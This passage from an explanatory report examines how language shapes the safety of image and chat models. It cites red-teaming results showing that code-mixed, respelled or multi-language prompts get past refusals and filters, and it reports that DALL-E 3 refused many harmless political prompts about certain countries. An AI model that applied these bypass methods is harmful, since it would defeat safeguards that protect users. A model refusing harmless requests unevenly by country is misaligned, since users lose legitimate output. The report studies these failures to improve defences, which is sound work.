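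Another test by Banerjee and colleagues is more direct evidence against an explanation based only on sensitive words. They translated only the most toxic words in the English prompts. If the models failed because they no longer recognised those words, this should have worked about as well as mixing the whole sentence. For Mistral in Bengali, full code-mixing had a success rate of 64%. Translating only the most toxic word gave 28%, and translating the top two gave 18%, which is about the rate for plain English. The corresponding rates for Spanish were 76%, 51% and 39%.

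Translating less toxic words had a much greater effect than translating the toxic ones. Success averaged about 64% to 65%, compared with 72% for full code-mixing. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the context around a toxic word matters more for refusal than the word itself. Poor comprehension could also have lowered the rates for translated toxic words, because a model that doesn't understand the key word can't carry out the request. They did not measure relevance, so they can't rule this out.

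Both accounts may be partly right. A change in the surrounding language could explain why attacks on Llama succeeded more often with ordinary code-mixing, and fragmented words could explain why respelling raised the success rate further. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare English and code-mixed prompts, each with the sensitive words spelled normally and phonetically.

### How far the results extend

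The respelling experiment covers only Hindi mixed with English, but there is related evidence for Urdu, which sounds similar to Hindi and which many people also type in Latin letters. *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) tested seven models on English, mixed and fully transliterated Urdu inputs. The models were worse at detecting unsafe content in the mixed and transliterated inputs, especially when a message hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating a plan. Instruction-tuned and reasoning models declined less. These were also text models, and results may differ for languages with more settled Latin spellings.

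The image experiment used about 22 prompts per category, so a difference of 10 or 15 points within one category may mean little. A language model judged the outputs. In the text experiment this was GPT-4o-mini, one of the models being tested, although volunteers also labelled some replies. The judge's errors could explain ChatGPT's rise from 22% to 67% only if they differed greatly between the three forms, but they matter more for the smaller differences with Gemini 2.5.

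The researchers could not look inside the commercial image generators, and all their evidence on layers comes from one text model with 8 billion parameters. ChatGPT's high relevance and rising success are consistent with the same mechanism, but also with a text filter in front of the generator that fails on respelled words, as OpenAI's moderation filter did. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because retraining the chat model would not fix a separate filter. OpenAI has since replaced the generator, so the rates may no longer describe what ChatGPT users would get.

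## Translating or rewriting the prompt before an image is made

A service can translate each prompt into English and run its existing English filter on the result, rather than train a filter on Hausa, Hindi and their mixtures with English. Some commercial services translate prompts anyway because their generators were built for English. Translation can make a service safer or less safe, depending on whether the filter runs before or after it.

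### Why the order of translation and filtering matters

Suppose a drawing website for schools forbids pictures of alcohol, and its English word list contains "wine" and "rum". One Swedish pupil types "en flaska vin" ("a bottle of wine") and another types "ett soligt rum" ("a sunny room"). If the site filters before it translates, the first prompt passes because "vin" is not on the list. The translator then turns it into English, and the generator draws the wine. The filter blocks the second prompt because "rum", the Swedish word for "room", is on the list. If the site translates first, it blocks the first prompt and allows the second.

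Other services have a chat model handle both translation and safety. The model either refuses the Swedish prompt or writes a new one, perhaps with grape juice in the bottle. This works only if the model understands Swedish and has learned to refuse or soften requests in it. A filter can also check the new prompt, but an English filter helps only if the chat model writes in English.

The outcome also depends on which text the generator receives. Suppose a translator keeps the unsafe meaning of 80% of unsafe Hausa prompts. Suppose also that an English filter catches 90% of those translations, none of the other translations, and 5% of unsafe prompts left in Hausa. The table shows the results for these invented numbers.

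| Design | Filter stops the prompt | Translation loses the unsafe meaning | Unsafe request reaches the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then translate | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| Translate, filter, draw from the translation | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Translate for the filter only, draw from the Hausa | 72% | 0% | 28% |

If the generator handles only English, filtering before translating is worse than not translating, because translation turns the request into a prompt the generator can use. When the generator draws from the filtered translation, a bad translation garbles the request for both the filter and the generator, and the user usually gets a useless picture. When the filter checks the translation but the generator receives the original Hausa, the same translation errors let unsafe requests through, provided that the generator handles Hausa. This last design therefore becomes riskier as generators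 handle more languages.

### What providers translate, rewrite and restrict

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 translated non-English prompts into English and rewrote them before generating an image. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent prompts in 15 languages to three commercial systems and collected the rewritten versions. All of DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts were in English.

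GPT-Image-1.5, a later OpenAI generator, did not always rewrite prompts in English. Developers can choose the language model that rewrites its prompts, and Urman and colleagues chose GPT-5.4-nano, which returned 52.6% of the rewritten prompts in a language other than English. About one in six of the original prompts was already in English, so the share among the rest was about 62%. The share ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the language, country and subject. An English-only filter placed after this step would often receive a prompt it could not process.

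According to Google Cloud's developer instructions, *Set text prompt language*, Imagen detects prompts in Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish and translates them into English. It uses prompts in any other language as they are, which may give unexpected results, and returns no error code. Google Cloud also notes that Imagen models natively support only English.

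Imagen has a separate rewriting step in which a language model adds detail to the prompt. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that this step is on by default for some versions of Imagen 3 and 4, and that developers receive the rewritten prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words. In the tests by Urman and colleagues, Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, even when the original was in Arabic, Finnish or Ukrainian, which are not on Google's translation list. The rewriter probably translated them. If so, a developer who turns it off to keep users' wording may also lose translation for those languages.

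Adobe (2023) announced support for prompts in more than 100 languages in Firefly, its image service. Firefly still shows a warning when a prompt appears to be in an unsupported language.

These lists cover the languages that users can type, but a provider may not have tested its safeguards in all of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives detailed results for the text and image checks but does not break them down by language, and neither does the card for Images 2.5. Outside researchers can examine rewriting only if the provider returns the rewritten text. xAI also rewrites prompts but stopped returning the rewritten text around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave it out.

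### English and Dutch prompts on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion

*Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared DALL-E 3, which translates prompts, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which does not. Pladet used chatbots to write 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts in English, then had ChatGPT translate them into Dutch. Pladet submitted both versions to each system and graded the images on a scale from 0 (safe) to 5.

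The table shows the share of prompts that each system blocked and the share that produced an image graded 1 or higher. Grade 1 covers mild content, such as partial nudity or a soldier holding a weapon without using it.

| System | Subject | Blocked, English → Dutch | Graded 1 or more, English → Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Sexual | 95% → 94% | 0.2% → 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual | 58% → 11% | 10.0% → 2.2% |
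| DALL-E 3 | Violent | 45% → 66% | 37.4% → 26.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violent | 0% → 0% | 36.6% → 10.0% |

The drop from 58% to 11% seems to have occurred because the generator often misunderstood the Dutch prompts, not because the filter failed in Dutch. Pladet's code shows that Stable Diffusion's filter checks the finished picture, not the prompt, and it had fewer sexual pictures to block in Dutch. In English, it flagged 288 pictures and let through 50 that contained some nudity. In Dutch, it flagged 57 and let through 11. If every flagged picture was sexual, the filter caught 288 of 338 (85%) in English and 57 of 68 (84%) in Dutch. Nobody graded the flagged pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that the filter worked about equally well in both languages.

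Pladet measured comprehension differently, using CLIP to score how closely each picture matched its prompt. For sexual prompts on Stable Diffusion, the median score was almost the same in English (0.243) and Dutch (0.240). This does not show that Stable Diffusion interpreted the Dutch prompts correctly, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the same version of CLIP as its text encoder. If CLIP misinterprets a Dutch prompt, the picture will reflect the same misinterpretation and still score well. DALL-E 3 generated its pictures from an English translation, which may be why its Dutch prompts scored lower (0.188) than its English ones (0.236).

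DALL-E 3 blocked sexual prompts at nearly equal rates in Dutch and English, as would be expected if the service translated prompts well and then filtered them. But a filter that handled Dutch directly would give the same result, and Pladet could not turn the translation off or see where the filter ran. The comparison with Stable Diffusion doesn't isolate the effect of translation either, because the two systems have different generators and different kinds of filter. Dutch is also easy to translate into English.

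Other results from the thesis suggest that translation did not make Dutch and English prompts equivalent. DALL-E 3 blocked violent prompts more often in Dutch than in English, whereas a faithful translation followed by an English filter should have produced similar rates. When Pladet submitted longer versions of the sexual prompts that had been blocked, DALL-E 3 accepted 93 of 470 in Dutch and 47 of 474 in English. Most of the resulting pictures were harmless, and only seven of the Dutch and four of the English ones contained nudity.

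The results for violent prompts also show that better comprehension can lead to more harmful images. DALL-E 3 blocked two-thirds of the Dutch prompts, yet 26% of them led to a picture graded as violent, compared with 10% for Stable Diffusion, which blocked none. Translation may explain much of this difference, because DALL-E 3 received an English version of requests that Stable Diffusion had to interpret in Dutch.

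### How rewriting can make a prompt safer

Rewriting can remove the unsafe part of a request and still give the user an image. Pladet scored prompts with Perspective before and after DALL-E 3 rewrote them. The median score for sexual content fell from 0.57 to 0.06 in English and from 0.37 to 0.07 in Dutch. For violent prompts, the median threat score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 in English but rose from 0.04 to 0.14 in Dutch. Pladet suggests that Perspective may have had trouble with the original Dutch. If so, the low starting score was unreliable, and the rise does not show that rewriting made the prompts more violent.

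The large fall for sexual prompts may also overstate the effect. DALL-E 3 returns a rewritten prompt only when it produces a picture, and it refused about 95% of the sexual prompts. If the medians for the original prompts include refused ones, part of the fall comes from comparing all the originals with rewrites of the few that were mild enough to pass.

OpenAI has since trained a newer system, Images 2.0, to make such changes deliberately. Its thinking mode reasons about a request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn unsafe requests into safe ones. In tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 6.7% of the pictures made in thinking mode broke OpenAI's rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. OpenAI attributes the lower rate to this training, although thinking mode differs in other ways too. The training may work less well in languages that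 the model understands poorly.

### Stereotypes added by rewriting

The same step can make harmless pictures more stereotyped. Urman and colleagues measured this with WORLDVIEW, a set of 8,960 prompts published in September 2026. It contains 280 everyday descriptions in English, such as "a living room", on 14 subjects including housing, politics and fashion. Each also has 31 versions that name a country or region and are written in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Native speakers checked the translations. The researchers collected responses from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

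Their first measure shows how far naming a place moves the rewritten prompt from the version without one:

**Markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)**

Here e₀ is the vector for the rewritten English prompt without a country, and e_c is the vector for the rewritten prompt about place c. A higher score means a larger change. The United States had the lowest average with all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), so American scenes were closest to the default. The United Kingdom had the next lowest. Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47, followed closely by countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The prompts differed in language as well as country, so translation may account for some of the difference between Finland and the United States.

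A high score is not necessarily bad, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The second measure tests whether the rewriter keeps adding the same few words regardless of subject:

**Flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2**

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to a place. Spread is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. For example, if 18% of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of prompts gained at least one of the ten words, the score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

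By this measure, the worst results were for Switzerland and the Nordic countries, which are Western. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.55 for Finland with Swedish prompts. The rewriters added words such as "snow" and "pine" to Finnish scenes even when the subject was advertising, politics or family life. Non-Western places often scored lower because more of their distinctive words appeared only where they suited the subject, but those words were often clichés. Egyptian prompts gained pyramids and sphinxes, Saudi ones deserts and palms, and Mexican ones sombreros and cacti. For example, DALL-E 3 turned a request for a person doing sports in Egypt into a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

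Urman and colleagues tested whether such words affect the picture by giving the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open models that do no rewriting, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They used English prompts about Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and had another model describe the pictures. With the rewritten prompts, the average flattening score, now calculated from the descriptions, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 on SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 on FLUX. It was only after rewriting that kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones became distinctive of the United Kingdom.

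The image model and all its settings stayed the same, so the rewritten text caused the change. But both image models also produced stereotypes from the original prompts. For India, they drew bindis and dhotis, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

Urman and colleagues repeated the test for Switzerland to separate the effects of rewriting from those of translation. They compared pictures from translated prompts, from English prompts that named Switzerland, and from rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting introduced lederhosen and fondue, whereas the differences between the translated and English versions mostly involved words with no cultural meaning, such as "billboard". This suggests that a service could avoid most of the clichés by asking the language model to translate faithfully and change only what is unsafe. Nobody has tested whether such a limited rewrite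 would keep the safety benefit.

A text filter is little help here. A filter that runs before the rewriter never checks the added words, and one that runs afterwards is unlikely to block words as harmless as "snow" or "pyramid". Developers could instead count the words their rewriter adds for each country, as Urman and colleagues did, and change its instructions when the same words keep appearing.

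### How translation fails

Low-resource languages are the most obvious weakness, because machine translators are trained on the same uneven supply of text as other language models. Google's list for Imagen includes no African language. If the rewriter does not translate a Hausa prompt either, an English-only model receives the Hausa text, which would usually lead to a comprehension failure.

Code-mixed prompts cause problems before translation, when the service decides whether to translate. A language detector that gives one label to a whole Hindi-English prompt might classify it as Hindi, English or a third language that also uses Latin letters. If the label is English, an automatic system would leave the Hindi part untranslated.

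Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *PC²*, found that politically sensitive prompts that ChatGPT always blocked in English succeeded up to 86% of the time when they mixed several languages. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* reports that translating prompts before filtering them reduced the success rate to 14% to 18%, and that also inspecting the finished image reduced it to 11%.

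Adobe's *Prompt triggers a language warning* (2026) explains that Firefly sometimes mistakes short English prompts for an unsupported language. Short texts give a language detector few clues, and image prompts are often a few words long. The developer's settings can also cause errors. Google's page states in one passage that Imagen detects the language automatically when a developer specifies none, but in another that the default is English. If the default is English, an application that leaves out the setting could send Hindi prompts through untranslated.

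Local terms such as "banku" may have no English equivalent, and a translator can mistake a name such as "Ewe" for an ordinary word. Mistranslation affects safety when it turns an insult or drug slang into something neutral in English. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt has more context than a word-by-word translator and may recover the meaning. Even a perfect translation does not help a filter catch harms that its categories omit, such as breaches of local religious customs.

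Rewriting may work better than translation for the Hindi-English prompts with phonetic spellings, which ChatGPT could evidently interpret. If its chat model rewrote the request in standard English before filtering, the sensitive words would have their usual spellings. OpenAI's moderation filter, which missed most of the respelled prompts, might catch more of them. But a rewriter can also replace an explicit word with a milder description of the same scene, which gives the filter less to detect.

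Translation can also expose harmless prompts to uneven rules. WORLDVIEW's political prompts include ordinary requests, such as one for an opposition politician. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, 66% about Taiwan, 52% about Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50% about Russia, but less than 17% for English-speaking countries. If DALL-E 3 filtered the translations, its filter must have reacted to the country or to how the rewriter described the scene, not to the original language. If it filtered the originals, language could be responsible. Urman and colleagues changed the country and the language together, so their results fit either explanation.

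Newer systems refused fewer prompts. GPT-Image-1.5 refused no more than 20% of prompts on any subject, with no major differences between countries. Imagen 4 produced a picture for every prompt within the five attempts allowed. These tests used harmless prompts, so a low refusal rate is good for users but does not show whether the systems would block unsafe requests.

### What an image classifier adds

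A check on the finished picture does not depend on the service correctly detecting, translating or understanding the prompt's language. OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 show how much protection would remain if the text checks failed completely. A separate model graded the pictures from the adversarial prompts, and OpenAI calculated how many of the forbidden ones each check would have caught.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
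|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Missed by the image check, as a share of all pictures | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The last row is calculated from OpenAI's counts. In the ordinary mode, the image check alone missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the two checks together missed 27. If the prompt check caught nothing in some language but the generator and image check worked as they did in this test, the share of forbidden pictures reaching users would roughly triple, from 0.9% to 2.8%. In thinking mode it would nearly double, and the real increase could be larger because a model that understood the language less well might also turn fewer unsafe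 requests into safe ones.

On a later test set, OpenAI compared Images 2.0 with the two models in Images 2.5. The complete system let through a harmful picture for 1.64% of prompts with Images 2.0, 1.41% with GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 1.09% with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. These differences were not statistically significant. For Sunburst, the rate was 0.52% for sexual content and 2.86% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Wrongdoing may be harder to detect because a picture that helps with fraud can look like an ordinary document, while nudity is visible in the picture itself.

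An image classifier covers only the harms its developer chose to include. Stable Diffusion's filter compares each picture with 17 fixed vectors for sensitive concepts, and it flagged none of the 1,000 pictures Pladet made from violent prompts. Gemini 2.5's filter had a gap for hateful social media posts. Some harms also depend on facts the picture doesn't show. A picture of a politician at a rally may be harmless or a forgery, depending on whether the rally took place.

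Even when the prompt is translated, the language problem returns if the image contains writing. Older generators produced mostly nonsense in scripts such as Devanagari, so a hateful slogan in Hindi would have been illegible. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Images 2.0 as much better at non-Latin writing, particularly in Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. A classifier now has to interpret that writing as well as the scene around it.

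Harmful text in images can include instructions as well as slogans. When OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for infographics on making dangerous substances, an expert found that a few were accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that checks all inputs and outputs against a special biological policy. In a test on 772 such images, OpenAI found that the monitor performed about as well as its monitors for text, but it did not report which languages the images contained. Much of the danger in an infographic is in its labels, so a monitor that handles English well could miss the same instructions in Bengali.

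Image checks can also block harmless pictures. Users of OpenAI's products make 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so a classifier that wrongly blocked one harmless picture in a thousand would reject about 4 million a week. If a developer lowered the blocking threshold to make up for a weak text filter in Hausa, these errors would increase for users of every language. The developer could limit the increase to Hausa prompts by setting a separate threshold for each language, but the service would then have to identify the language correctly.
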